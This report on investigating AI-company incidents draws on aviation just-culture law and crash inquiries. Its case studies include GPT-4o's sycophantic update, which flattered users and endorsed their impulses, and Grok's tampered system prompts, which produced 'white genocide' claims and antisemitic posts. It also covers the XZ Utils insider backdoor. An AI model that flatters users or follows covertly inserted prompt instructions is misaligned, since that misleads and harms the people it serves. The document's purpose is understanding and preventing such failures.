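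A 2003 EU directive required member states to run confidential, non-punitive reporting schemes, and Regulation 376/2014 went further. Since November 2015 it has barred aviation employers from penalising staff on the basis of a report they wrote or one that mentions them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone showed both a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and so caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. The European definition of just culture that SKYbrary reproduces likewise excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Lawyers could argue either way about whether such exceptions would apply to the engineer who skipped review. The regulation also requires employers to consult staff representatives before adopting internal just-culture rules, which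 partly answers Dekker's objection.

None of these laws covers AI developers, and whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report wrongdoing rather than people who admit a mistake. A developer would have to make the promise in its own policy. It could not copy NASA's method exactly, because removing a name protects a pilot only if nobody else knows who was flying. In the 2 a.m. case, the log already shows whose account was used. Reason accepted that small companies can rarely guarantee anonymity. A developer could still promise not to use the engineer's explanation against her, while remaining free to act on the log.

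British Airways had a scheme closer to this situation. The airline scanned its flight recorders for events outside safe limits, so it learned of problems whether or not the crew reported them. In serious cases, a representative of the pilots' union discussed the event with the crew and kept their identities from management. An AI company could similarly appoint someone outside the engineer's chain of command to take her account, although this would achieve little if her manager could read the edit log.

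### What happened to reporting

Denmark's experience is some of the better evidence that protection changes what people report, partly because reports there lost their confidentiality before Parliament restored it. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports it received. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen.

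The 2001 law reversed this. Denmark's own paper to an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), says that reports of flight events rose by more than 75% and that the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen later put the average at about 3,700 a year.

For air traffic control, Global Aviation Information Network gives 980 reports in the first year under the new law, against 15 the year before. The totals are not directly comparable because the earlier 15 were all losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of these under the new law, roughly three times as many as before. Most of the other reports must have concerned lesser events that controllers had not previously reported.

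Even the tripling of reports can't be credited to protection alone. Reporting became compulsory on the same day it became confidential, and the air traffic service also ran a briefing campaign, accepted reports electronically and set up a department with six investigators. Any of these changes could have raised the numbers. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence of the effect of protection, since the main change then was the loss of confidentiality, but it is only one comparison in a small country.

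More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason described a Swedish study, mostly of individual workplace accidents, in which a new incident-reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from the workforce, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. When researchers then trained people to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. At British Airways, however, which normally did not discipline crews who reported, reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason took this as a sign of success, although the airline graded the risks itself.

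Fear can distort what people say without reducing how often they report. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an anonymous organisation with 1,400 employees, 400 of them front-line operators, for two years. About six months in, the organisation stopped sending incident reports to line managers, who typically responded with a reprimand or extra training, and began sending them to a confidential safety staff made up of operators. Under the old system, people had been quick to confess because a brief admission of human error satisfied the manager and ended the questions. "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", one operator said, adding that the manager had encouraged this. After the change, people filed more reports and described more of the underlying causes.

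This matters for the 2 a.m. case because a company could receive a prompt apology from the engineer and believe it had the full story. But Dekker and Laursen give no figures for the increase in reporting, had no comparison group, and were closely involved with the new safety staff whose work they were assessing. In their interviews, operators said they reported more mainly because they felt they could make a difference, and the absence of punishment came second. A company that promises immunity and then does nothing with the answers may therefore not hear much more than before.

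There is a lot of health care research on just culture, but little on whether it makes staff more candid. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative studies published from January 2021 to July 2026. Supportive and non-punitive responses were generally associated with less distress among staff and less harm to their careers. But none of the studies followed staff over time to see whether such responses led them to report more incidents or speak up more, and only one measured disclosure. Most were surveys taken at a single point in time, so some staff may have been less distressed simply because less had gone wrong where they worked.

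Other recent work has similar limits. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) did look at error reporting before and after a just-culture programme for head nurses at one Egyptian hospital, but it had no control group. *Just culture and its influence on nurse interns' willingness to report* (Dwidar, Fakhry and Abdel-Hamed, 2025) surveyed 163 trainees about whether they would report a near miss, but saying they would is easier than reporting one.

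Research laboratories may be a closer match for AI companies than hospital wards. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who work with infectious agents, and 12 of them said that people in their organisations reported only serious incidents. Their reasons included blame, stigma, fear of losing the job and complicated paperwork. One described a colleague who got HIV samples in the eyes and hesitated to tell the supervisor for fear of a scolding. In another laboratory, a centrifuge exploded and people accused its last user of not balancing the tubes, although nobody there balanced them. The engineer whose account made the 2 a.m. edit could be blamed in the same way. The interviewees came from Vijayan's own network and the paper has not been peer reviewed, so the 12-out-of-15 result is weak evidence about laboratories in general.

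Together, these studies are fair evidence that people say less when their words can be used against them. There is much less evidence that protecting them makes the work safer, and none of the studies covered an AI company.

### Blameless reviews in software and AI

Software companies took a simpler approach than aviation, because a blameless postmortem does not sort people by culpability. Google tells its teams to decide in advance what triggers a review, including any data loss and any release that the on-call engineer has to roll back, so being reviewed does not imply suspicion. John Allspaw, writing about Etsy, argued that engineers are still accountable in a blameless review because they have to help the company become safer. That obligation may not satisfy a colleague who has repeatedly cleaned up after the same person. James Reason thought that seeing habitual rule-breakers go unpunished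 damages morale and makes the disciplinary system less credible.

Two AI developers published reviews in this style in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

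OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It chose the favourable numbers over their impressions, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. A log of the training run would not contain the testers' unease, so the disclosure depended on someone voicing it and someone else admitting to having overruled it. OpenAI named neither and described the decision as the company's own. Readers learn what it weighed and decided, but not who could have stopped the launch or whether the testers had any way to press their objection. OpenAI said that it would in future treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good.

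Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, is more technical. It describes three overlapping faults that made Claude models worse for some users in August and early September. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, which sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word.

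Anthropic was frank about its methods in the review. It said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had not connected a rise in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change made that day. Its privacy rules had also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic disclosed less about individual decisions than OpenAI did. The review doesn't identify anyone as having approved the traffic change or dismissed the complaints. It also doesn't describe what the engineers believed at the time, which Allspaw would have asked them first.

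Both reviews show that an AI developer can explain a failure publicly without blaming an employee. They are weaker evidence that staff spoke freely, because a company edits what it publishes and has a reputation to defend. Anthropic, for example, used its review to deny that it ever lowers quality because of demand. Both are also easy cases for a blameless method, since neither company suggested that anyone meant harm.

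### When employer and employee want different things

Blameless review works best when the employer and the employee want the same outcome. An airline and its pilots both want a safe landing, since the pilots are on board too. The method fails if the person answering the questions intended the harm.

In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and earned the trust of its maintainer, who gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases. Jia Tan then published versions containing hidden code that could let an attacker into affected machines. Reviewers who assumed good faith would have asked Jia Tan why the change had seemed reasonable and invited suggestions for improvement. They would still have found real weaknesses,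 such as a critical tool's dependence on one overstretched volunteer, but they would have left the attacker in charge of releases.

An employee's interests can also diverge from the employer's without sabotage. In July 2018 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc Express flight switched off the system that warns of nearby terrain and flew an approach that broke the rules. The plane touched the sea before climbing away. He did not want to crash, but he accepted a much larger risk than his employer would have, and he later tried to conceal what he had done. A promise of immunity might have persuaded him to tell the truth. But the airline would then have had to decide whether to let him keep flying, and if it could still dismiss him, he would have a reason to lie. An engineer whose bonus depends on shipping by Friday has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

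Supporters of protected testimony usually reply that saboteurs are rare and that every serious scheme excludes them. Reason's foreword to the 2004 guide puts the culpable share of the actions behind bad events at around 10%, in line with the figure he had cited earlier for maintenance, but an AI company is a more attractive target for infiltration than an airline's maintenance department. The exclusions also take effect only once somebody knows that they apply. In aviation, the police can pursue a saboteur separately from the crash investigators, and NASA's staff remove reports of crimes before they strip out the names. But that screening relies on what the reporter wrote, and a saboteur would describe a deliberate edit as a mistake.

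## The case for two separate inquiries

A company can try to both secure the evidence and protect its witnesses by giving each job to a separate inquiry, with its own staff, records and rules about what happens to an employee's answers. A handover rule sets out in advance what evidence moves a case from one inquiry to the other, or back.

Two teams can read the same edit log without making it less reliable, but witnesses become guarded once security staff can use their answers. People who favour separate inquiries therefore want the teams to share logs but keep interviews separate.

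### How aviation separates safety from blame

Aviation has had international rules on this since 1951, when the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted Annex 13 to the treaty on civil aviation. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces its basic rule, which is that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and employers may still do that elsewhere. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), the tenth edition of the annex, requires the safety investigation to be separate from any proceedings about blame, and suggests using different experts for each. (The current edition dates from July 2024.)

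Both inquiries still need the same wreckage and flight recorders. Under the 2010 edition, the lead safety investigator has unhampered access to them. If a court also needs custody of a recorder, a court official can carry it to the place where investigators read its data, so the court keeps custody throughout.

Interview statements get much more protection. The state running the investigation may not release them for any other purpose, unless its justice authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to this investigation and future ones. The same rule covers cockpit voice recordings, medical information and the opinions investigators express while analysing the data. ICAO's reason is that witnesses may otherwise stop talking openly. The exception weakens this protection, because a pilot can't know during the interview whether an official will later allow the statement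 to be released.

Even with this protection, the lead safety investigator must immediately make sure that the security authorities know about any suspected "unlawful interference", aviation's term for crimes such as hijacking and sabotage.

Under American law (section 1131 of title 49 of the U.S. Code), investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally have priority over those of other federal agencies. The others can take part, but they have no say in the board's decision on the probable cause. If a law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the NTSB, the board must make sure that the evidence is preserved, but it keeps its priority. It cedes priority to the FBI only if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that such an act may have caused the accident. Even then,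 the NTSB can continue its own investigation, and the agencies must exchange appropriate information in good time.

Section 1154 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over something the report mentions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) applies this bar only to the report that contains the board's findings on cause, and defines the investigator's factual report separately. Litigants argue about the boundary. In a case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a court struck out an NTSB report and parts of an expert's declaration, over the objection that factual information from such investigations is admissible. Section 1154 covers only damages suits, so it doesn't protect a pilot in a criminal trial. An AI company could borrow the general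 idea that anyone who wants to punish or sue has to prove the case again from the underlying facts.

### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Because this was in international waters, Annex 13 made Egypt responsible for the investigation, but Egypt delegated the work to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2002).

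Suspicion arose about two weeks later, when investigators matched the cockpit voice recorder to the flight data. Someone, apparently in the co-pilot's seat, had said a prayer before the autopilot disengaged and the plane began its dive, according to an Associated Press story in News On 6's *Sources* (1999). The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, said the evidence so far had shown no mechanical or weather-related cause. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the board planned to turn the case over to the FBI, partly because of the prayer, and that Egyptian officials objected, saying such prayers are part of everyday life in Egypt. The Independent's *The mystery of Flight 990 deepens* reported that the transfer had already happened.

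The transfer did not go ahead. USIA (1999), the American government's information agency, reported that Hall said the crash "might" be the result of a deliberate act, and that the NTSB, the FBI and Egypt agreed to do more work before deciding. Middle East Forum (1999) cited reports that President Clinton had blocked the transfer at the request of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak.

The disputed evidence was a short Arabic phrase. In a presentation called *Suicide Analysis*, the Egyptian team complained that the phrase had first been taken to mean "I place my fate in the hands of God". They said the correct meaning was "I rely on God", which ordinary Egyptians say very often, and the NTSB's own transcript had since adopted that translation. A safety team could resolve the dispute by preparing a literal translation with Egyptian colleagues, as the investigators began to do. This would have been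 harder if the American government had declared the case criminal.

The FBI took part in the EgyptAir crash inquiry while the NTSB led it. Two FBI agents and a psychologist were among seven experts who reached Cairo on 19 November to examine the backgrounds of the pilots and passengers. Law enforcement officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Playing Key Role in EgyptAir Crash Inquiry* thought the bureau benefited from this arrangement, because Egyptian protests over a criminal investigation could have blocked this work. But the arrangement also weakened the separation between safety and criminal investigations that is supposed to protect witnesses. Anyone in Cairo who spoke to the team about a pilot may have been helping with both at once.

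In March 2002 the NTSB concluded that EgyptAir 990 had crashed because of the relief first officer's control inputs, and said the reason for his actions was "not determined". The ten-hour flight carried two crews, and he was the co-pilot of the relief crew. According to Learmount, a London aviation journalist, the Egyptian team blamed a double failure in the actuators that move the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. He pointed out in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990* that the two sides' interpretations of the evidence agreed only on the plane's flight path.

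When the plane crashed, the statute gave the NTSB priority and had no clause on yielding it to the FBI, although the two agencies had an agreement dating from 1977. In November 2000, Congress added the clause and ordered the agencies to revise their agreement. The new clause would have settled who had to decide whether the NTSB should yield priority, but not what the prayer meant. The two presidents might still have become involved, since the Attorney General sits in the president's cabinet.

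### Germanwings 9525

The French handled a clearer case much more smoothly. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf flew into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Searchers found the cockpit voice recorder that afternoon, and it reached the BEA, the French air accident investigation office, the next day. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2016), about half a minute after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked throughout the ten-minute descent.

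After reading out the recorder, the investigators thought unlawful interference was probable. European law has safety investigators and judicial authorities cooperate through advance arrangements, as SKYbrary's *Regulation 996/2010 on the investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents* explains, and the BEA had signed one with the French justice ministry six months before the crash. That arrangement required the BEA to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately but let it decide whether to continue its own investigation, which it did.

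The criminal and safety investigators learned different things. Prosecutors found that the co-pilot had researched suicide methods and hidden an illness from his employer, according to Gulf Times' *Doctor urged psychiatric hospital for Germanwings pilot before crash*. The BEA set out to learn how a pilot with a severe mental disorder could be flying, according to its *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). It found that medical certification depended on pilots reporting their own decline between examinations. The co-pilot probably feared that reporting his would end his right to fly, and he had no specific insurance against the loss of income. The BEA made eleven safety recommendations, including one on reducing what else pilots lose when they lose their licence.

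This is some of the best support for continuing a safety investigation after a deliberate act. A criminal inquiry could establish what the co-pilot had done and planned, but he was dead, and the inquiry would not have removed the next pilot's reasons to stay silent in the same position. Proving that someone paid the engineer to make the 2 a.m. edit would likewise not fix the editing tool.

Even the BEA's crash investigators could not interview several of the co-pilot's doctors, who refused because German privacy law protects patients after death, the Daily Herald reported. The investigators therefore could not say with certainty what illness he had. Confidentiality had also helped to hide the danger before the crash. Some of the private doctors who treated him knew that he was a pilot but told neither the aviation authorities nor the airline, a BEA official said in Euronews' *Germanwings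 crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). According to the BEA's report, German rules gave no clear guidance on when a threat to the public outweighs a patient's privacy. Anyone who promises confidentiality to an engineer needs to decide beforehand when a threat to the public would override that promise.

Other countries have let the criminal case displace the safety investigation. In March 2026 ICAO announced an amendment to Annex 13 because some investigations into suspected unlawful interference had ended early or moved entirely to other organisations, and their final reports were late or never published. The amendment includes a note clarifying that states must finish a safety investigation even when an unlawful act is involved, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). It applies from November 2028. The law firm DAC Beachcroft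 considers parallel criminal or judicial proceedings the most common reason for delayed accident reports. So more than seventy years after the first edition of Annex 13, governments still find it hard to keep the two inquiries separate, even with independent agencies and a treaty to help them.

The two crashes are evidence that a handover rule helps investigators share physical evidence, and that a safety inquiry is still worth finishing after someone has found a culprit. They provide little evidence about candour, because both pilots under suspicion were dead and nobody could learn whether a promise of confidentiality would have persuaded them to talk.

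### A design for an AI developer

An AI developer could borrow most of these rules for an incident like the 2 a.m. edit. The design below is based on the aviation sources, but it is not an existing standard and has no track record.

The first step is to preserve logs automatically and for everyone. A flight recorder runs on every flight, so investigators who read one are not accusing anybody. In the same way, the company would continuously copy every prompt edit, approval and login to a store that the prompt team cannot alter. After any incident, it would lock the last month of records for all staff who can edit prompts. Security staff would not have to ask for one engineer's logs or disguise the request among others. They would therefore have much less reason to stay silent on the first morning, although a saboteur could still destroy evidence held elsewhere.

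The company then opens a safety investigation by default. The lead investigator writes to the whole prompt team that morning. Every team gets the same message after every incident, so it doesn't imply that anyone is a suspect. A security officer can sit beside the engineer who reads the logs, much as a court official travels with a flight recorder. If the case later becomes criminal, the officer can confirm that nobody changed the records.

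Before any incident, the company also has to write down which signs trigger a handover. For a prompt edit, the list might include the following:

- Someone tried to delete or alter the record of the edit.
- The login came from a machine or country that the account's owner does not use.
- The author disguised the sentence, for example by encoding it or burying it in an unrelated change.
- The same edit came back after the company had removed it.

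Neither the missing approval nor the political content of the sentence would be on this list, because a careless engineer testing political questions could produce both. The EgyptAir case shows the danger of relying on a few suggestive words. Someone who knows the prompt team's work should look for an innocent explanation of each sign before it counts, as Egyptians could for the prayer. The probability of sabotage that would justify a handover has to be calculated separately.

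The American statute also suggests a smaller step for weak suspicions. If security staff suspect sabotage but see none of the listed signs, they could ask for extra record-keeping and tighter limits on everyone's live edits, while the safety team stays in the lead. If a listed sign appears, somebody who runs neither inquiry, such as a board member, would hear from the safety lead and then decide whether to hand the case to security staff. After a handover, security staff would get first use of the evidence and interview the suspected engineer first, while the safety team continued interviewing everybody else. If security staff cleared the engineer, they would tell her so and return the case to the safety team.

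Logs and facts would pass to security, while interview statements would not.

| Material | Safety team | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Edit logs, approvals and login records | Yes | Yes |
| Notes of safety interviews | Yes | No, unless an outside person approves their release |
| Notes of security interviews | No | Yes |
| Monitoring records about one employee | No | Yes |
| Finished safety review | Yes | May read it, but may not use it as evidence for discipline |

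The difficult case is an engineer who admits to sabotage in a safety interview. Annex 13 requires the investigator to report the suspicion, whereas the French arrangement also required the BEA to pass on the relevant evidence. If a company copied the narrower Annex 13 duty, the safety lead would report only that there are grounds for a handover, and security staff would have to find their own evidence. Employees would probably trust this arrangement more, but it could leave a saboteur at work for longer. A sensible exception would cover imminent harm. If the engineer mentions another hidden edit that will go live at midnight, the interviewer should be free to report it at once, and the engineer should know about this exception before the interview starts.

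Before asking the first question, interviewers therefore have to tell staff which inquiry the interview belongs to. In a safety interview, the interviewer would tell the engineer who will read the notes, that security staff will not get them, and what the exceptions are. In a security interview, the interviewer would tell her that the company may use her answers to dismiss her. If a handover happens halfway through a safety interview, the interviewer stops and says so. These promises bind only the company, and a court may still be able to demand the notes.

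Finally, the safety team publishes its review inside the company whether or not security staff find a culprit. Annex 13 sets deadlines that make it harder to drop an inquiry quietly. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, lists a preliminary report within thirty days for accidents that draw heightened public attention. It also lists a final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise a public statement on each anniversary. A prompt edit is much simpler to investigate than a plane crash, so a company could aim for a preliminary report within a few days and a final one within a few weeks.

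In the 2 a.m. case, suppose the engineer tells the safety team that she had the test and live windows open side by side and typed in the wrong one. The logs show both sessions and none of the listed signs appears, so security staff never interview her. If the logs instead show at noon that someone used her account at 2:20 to try to erase the record of the edit, the board member hands the case to security staff and the safety team postpones its interview with her. Security staff start by finding out whether she or a thief was using the account.

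### Where the separation could break down

In most companies, both teams ultimately report to the same chief executive. Annex 13 requires an investigating authority that is independent of anyone who could interfere, and an executive who refused to pay for a night reviewer has a motive to blame a saboteur rather than a process gap. CERT's researchers found that insider-risk programmes ran best when they reported to the head of the organisation, so it makes more sense to move the safety team, which could report to a committee of the board. ICAO now advises states with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation or invite outside observers, and a developer could do the same with an independent outside evaluator. The evaluator would be less of a check if the executive hired it and could dismiss it.

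A small company may not have enough people for two separate inquiries. If only five engineers understand the prompt tool, the safety team will need help from some of them, and any of them could be the culprit. Accident investigators have a similar difficulty, because the people who know most about an aircraft work for its manufacturer and its airline. The BEA took technical advice from Airbus and Germanwings, and American law lets other agencies help the NTSB investigate but not decide the cause. The five engineers could explain how the tool works while someone from another team writes the findings. A start-up with twelve employees would probably have to hire an outsider for one of the two inquiries, and it might have nobody suitable during the first night.

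Running two inquiries also creates more opportunities for leaks. If the safety team suddenly cancels its interview with one engineer, her colleagues can guess why. In the EgyptAir case, news of the prayer and the planned FBI takeover reached the press before the agencies had agreed on a translation. Locked logs limit the damage a leak can do to the evidence, but they don't protect the engineer's reputation. A company can reduce the risk by scheduling interviews in no obvious order and postponing several at once, though this slows down the safety team.

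Staff may not trust the barrier between the two inquiries, because the same employer pays both teams. A single question from a security investigator about something an engineer had mentioned only in a safety interview could confirm their doubts. The company could keep the safety interview notes on a system that security staff can't open, let a staff representative inspect the record of who has read them, and punish anyone who breaches the barrier. These measures would show employees whether security staff had opened the notes, but not whether investigators from the two teams had talked informally. In aviation, a pilot who speaks to the NTSB is speaking to an agency that does not employ her, an advantage that a company cannot easily copy.

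A saboteur could also use the safety interview as cover. He could tell a plausible story about a confusing screen, learn from the questions how much the investigators know, and later claim that any evidence against him came from a protected conversation. With separate inquiries, the story would not help him much, because security staff would not see it and would judge him on the logs. The safety team could ask open questions and not show him the records. It should also note what evidence existed before each interview, so that security staff can prove where their evidence came from. He might still mislead the safety team into blaming the screen. Annex 13 requires investigators to reopen a closed case when significant new evidence appears, and a company would need the same rule. Until that evidence appeared, though, he would keep his job and his access.

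## Whether sabotage, carelessness and process gaps can be told apart early

All three positions depend on how soon a company can work out what an employee meant to do. If it learned within an hour that the engineer in the 2 a.m. case had typed into the wrong window, security and safety staff would have little to disagree about. If her intent stayed unclear for weeks, the company would have to decide how to treat her without knowing what she meant to do.

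### What the records show

A good log of a prompt edit records the account, the exact words that changed, the time, the machine, and any approval. Each of these supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. For example, 2 a.m. at headquarters may be mid-morning for an engineer in another country, and a manager may have approved an edit verbally even if the log shows no approval.

Deleted log entries are usually more informative. If the system numbers its entries and sends copies to a second store, investigators can see which entries are missing, which account removed them and what they contained. Without a second copy, investigators may not know anything is missing. They still have to establish why the entries were deleted, because engineers clear out old files and scheduled programs erase logs to save space.

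No field in the log records why someone made an edit. Investigators have to infer the reason from evidence such as the note the engineer attached to the change, her messages to colleagues, and whether she tried the sentence on the test version first. Concealment and repetition are the strongest signs of intent a log is likely to contain, because an honest mistake gives little reason for either. For example, ByteDance alleged that its former intern tampered with code in both June and July, which would suggest intent more strongly than a single bad edit. Still, an honest engineer may hide an embarrassing mistake, and a saboteur can attach a sensible note.

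The team's older logs also help. Suppose the engineer's colleagues made 40 urgent edits at night over the past six months, 35 of them without approval. Before interviewing anyone, investigators would know that colleagues usually skipped review for such edits, which is part of what they need for the substitution test. They would not yet know whether she skipped it for an ordinary reason.

### Three explanations from xAI

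xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on his social network X. In 2025 it publicly explained three bad changes to Grok, and in each case it disclosed different things about the cause.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and xAI removed it once they pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. In another post, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he wished the employee had talked to him first.

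If Babuschkin was right, either the employee carelessly broke a rule requiring a second person's approval, or xAI had no such rule, which would be a process gap. Babuschkin did not say which, and in the posts that Nolan reported he announced no new check. He said the system was working as it should because the prompts were open to users, but users can catch a bad edit only after it has gone live. He also didn't explain how he knew what the employee had been thinking, and xAI did not name the employee, who could have confirmed or disputed his account. The employee's previous job at OpenAI is almost no evidence of intent, although some readers may have taken it as a hint of disloyalty because Musk was feuding with OpenAI's executives at the time.

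In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific Standard Time on 14 May (possibly 4:15 local time, since California was on daylight time). The edit had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

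xAI did not say who made the edit or how that person got around the review. The phrase "rogue employee" came from one of Grok's own replies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust the chatbot's account of its own prompt, because chatbots make things up. According to VentureBeat, it remained unclear whether the edit was a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or an experiment that went wrong. Platformer also pointed out that Musk often shared similar claims about South Africa. This explains why people speculated about him, but it isn't evidence that he knew about the edit.

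The word "circumvented" rules out the simplest process gap, in which a company never required review, but leaves open how the review was bypassed. Someone who forged an approval would look much more like a saboteur than someone who pressed an emergency override button that the whole team used. If any employee could press that button without setting off an alert, xAI also had a process gap.

xAI said that it had conducted a "thorough investigation". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) appeared less than 44 hours after the edit and already covered the statement. A company can trace an edit in that time, and it may also be able to interview the person responsible, but xAI published no finding about motive. Platformer noted as well that someone had deleted many of Grok's replies within hours. Removing offensive posts is a normal part of the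 repair, so this deletion shouldn't count as a sign of sabotage, even though it made the incident harder for outsiders to study.

xAI explained the July incident without mentioning any individual. Grok had praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), an update to code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said this had made Grok "susceptible" to users' posts, including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also reported. The timing fits what outsiders saw, because sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. on Tuesday 8 July, and NPR's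 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that the bot appeared to stop giving text answers by that afternoon.

xAI found the harmful lines through ablations, according to its technical account, which Willison (2025) reproduced. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the behaviour goes away. One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. This is a good way to find out which words caused the behaviour, but it can't show who restored them or why.

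Some journalists pointed to a different change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR also traced the behaviour to a weekend update. If they are right, the cause was at least partly a change xAI chose openly, not an accident in old code. xAI evidently did not blame that line, because the revised prompt kept a version of it, with the condition that empirical evidence must support the claims, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*. Both changes may have contributed. Any antisemitic posts from before 11 p.m. on 7 July would help separate the two explanations, since the code update could not have caused them.

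xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt. It did not say who had written the update or whether anyone had reviewed it. The checks it promised in May covered edits to the prompt, so an engineer could perhaps have followed them and still changed Grok's instructions through other code. On 21 July, sixteen members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had added since May and whether it had followed its usual process in July, in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They thought the incidents revealed significant gaps in how xAI reviewed Grok before release.

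In all three cases, xAI located a harmful instruction within days. It offered a motive only for the February case, and everything the public knows about the person or the missing check comes from the company. xAI's investigators may have known much more than they published, so these incidents are better evidence of what outsiders can learn early than of what a company can learn.

### An illustrative calculation

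An investigator with access to the logs can tell sabotage, carelessness and process gaps apart better than an outsider can. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate roughly how much better.

Suppose a chatbot starts giving an unapproved answer, and the company initially puts the chance of sabotage at 2%, a careless change at 28% and a process gap at 70%. It then finds that someone made the edit behind the answer at night without review. Suppose such an edit would be involved in 60% of incidents caused by sabotage, 20% of those caused by a careless change and 2% of those caused by a process gap. The last figure is low because most process gaps would show up in ordinary daytime work.

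The investigator can combine these figures using Bayes' rule. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.012 for sabotage, 0.056 for a careless change and 0.014 for a process gap. Dividing each by their total, 0.082, gives about 15%, 68% and 17%. The evidence has made sabotage seven times as likely as before, but a careless change is still by far the most likely explanation.

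Next, the investigator finds that someone deleted the logs of the edit. Suppose the probability of such a deletion is 0.5 under sabotage, 0.02 under a careless change and 0.01 under a process gap. Repeating the calculation raises the probability of sabotage to about 83%.

| | Sabotage | Careless change | Process gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 2% | 28% | 70% |
| Probability of a night-time edit without review | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
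| After finding such an edit | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Probability of deleted logs | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After finding deleted logs too | 83% | 15% | 2% |

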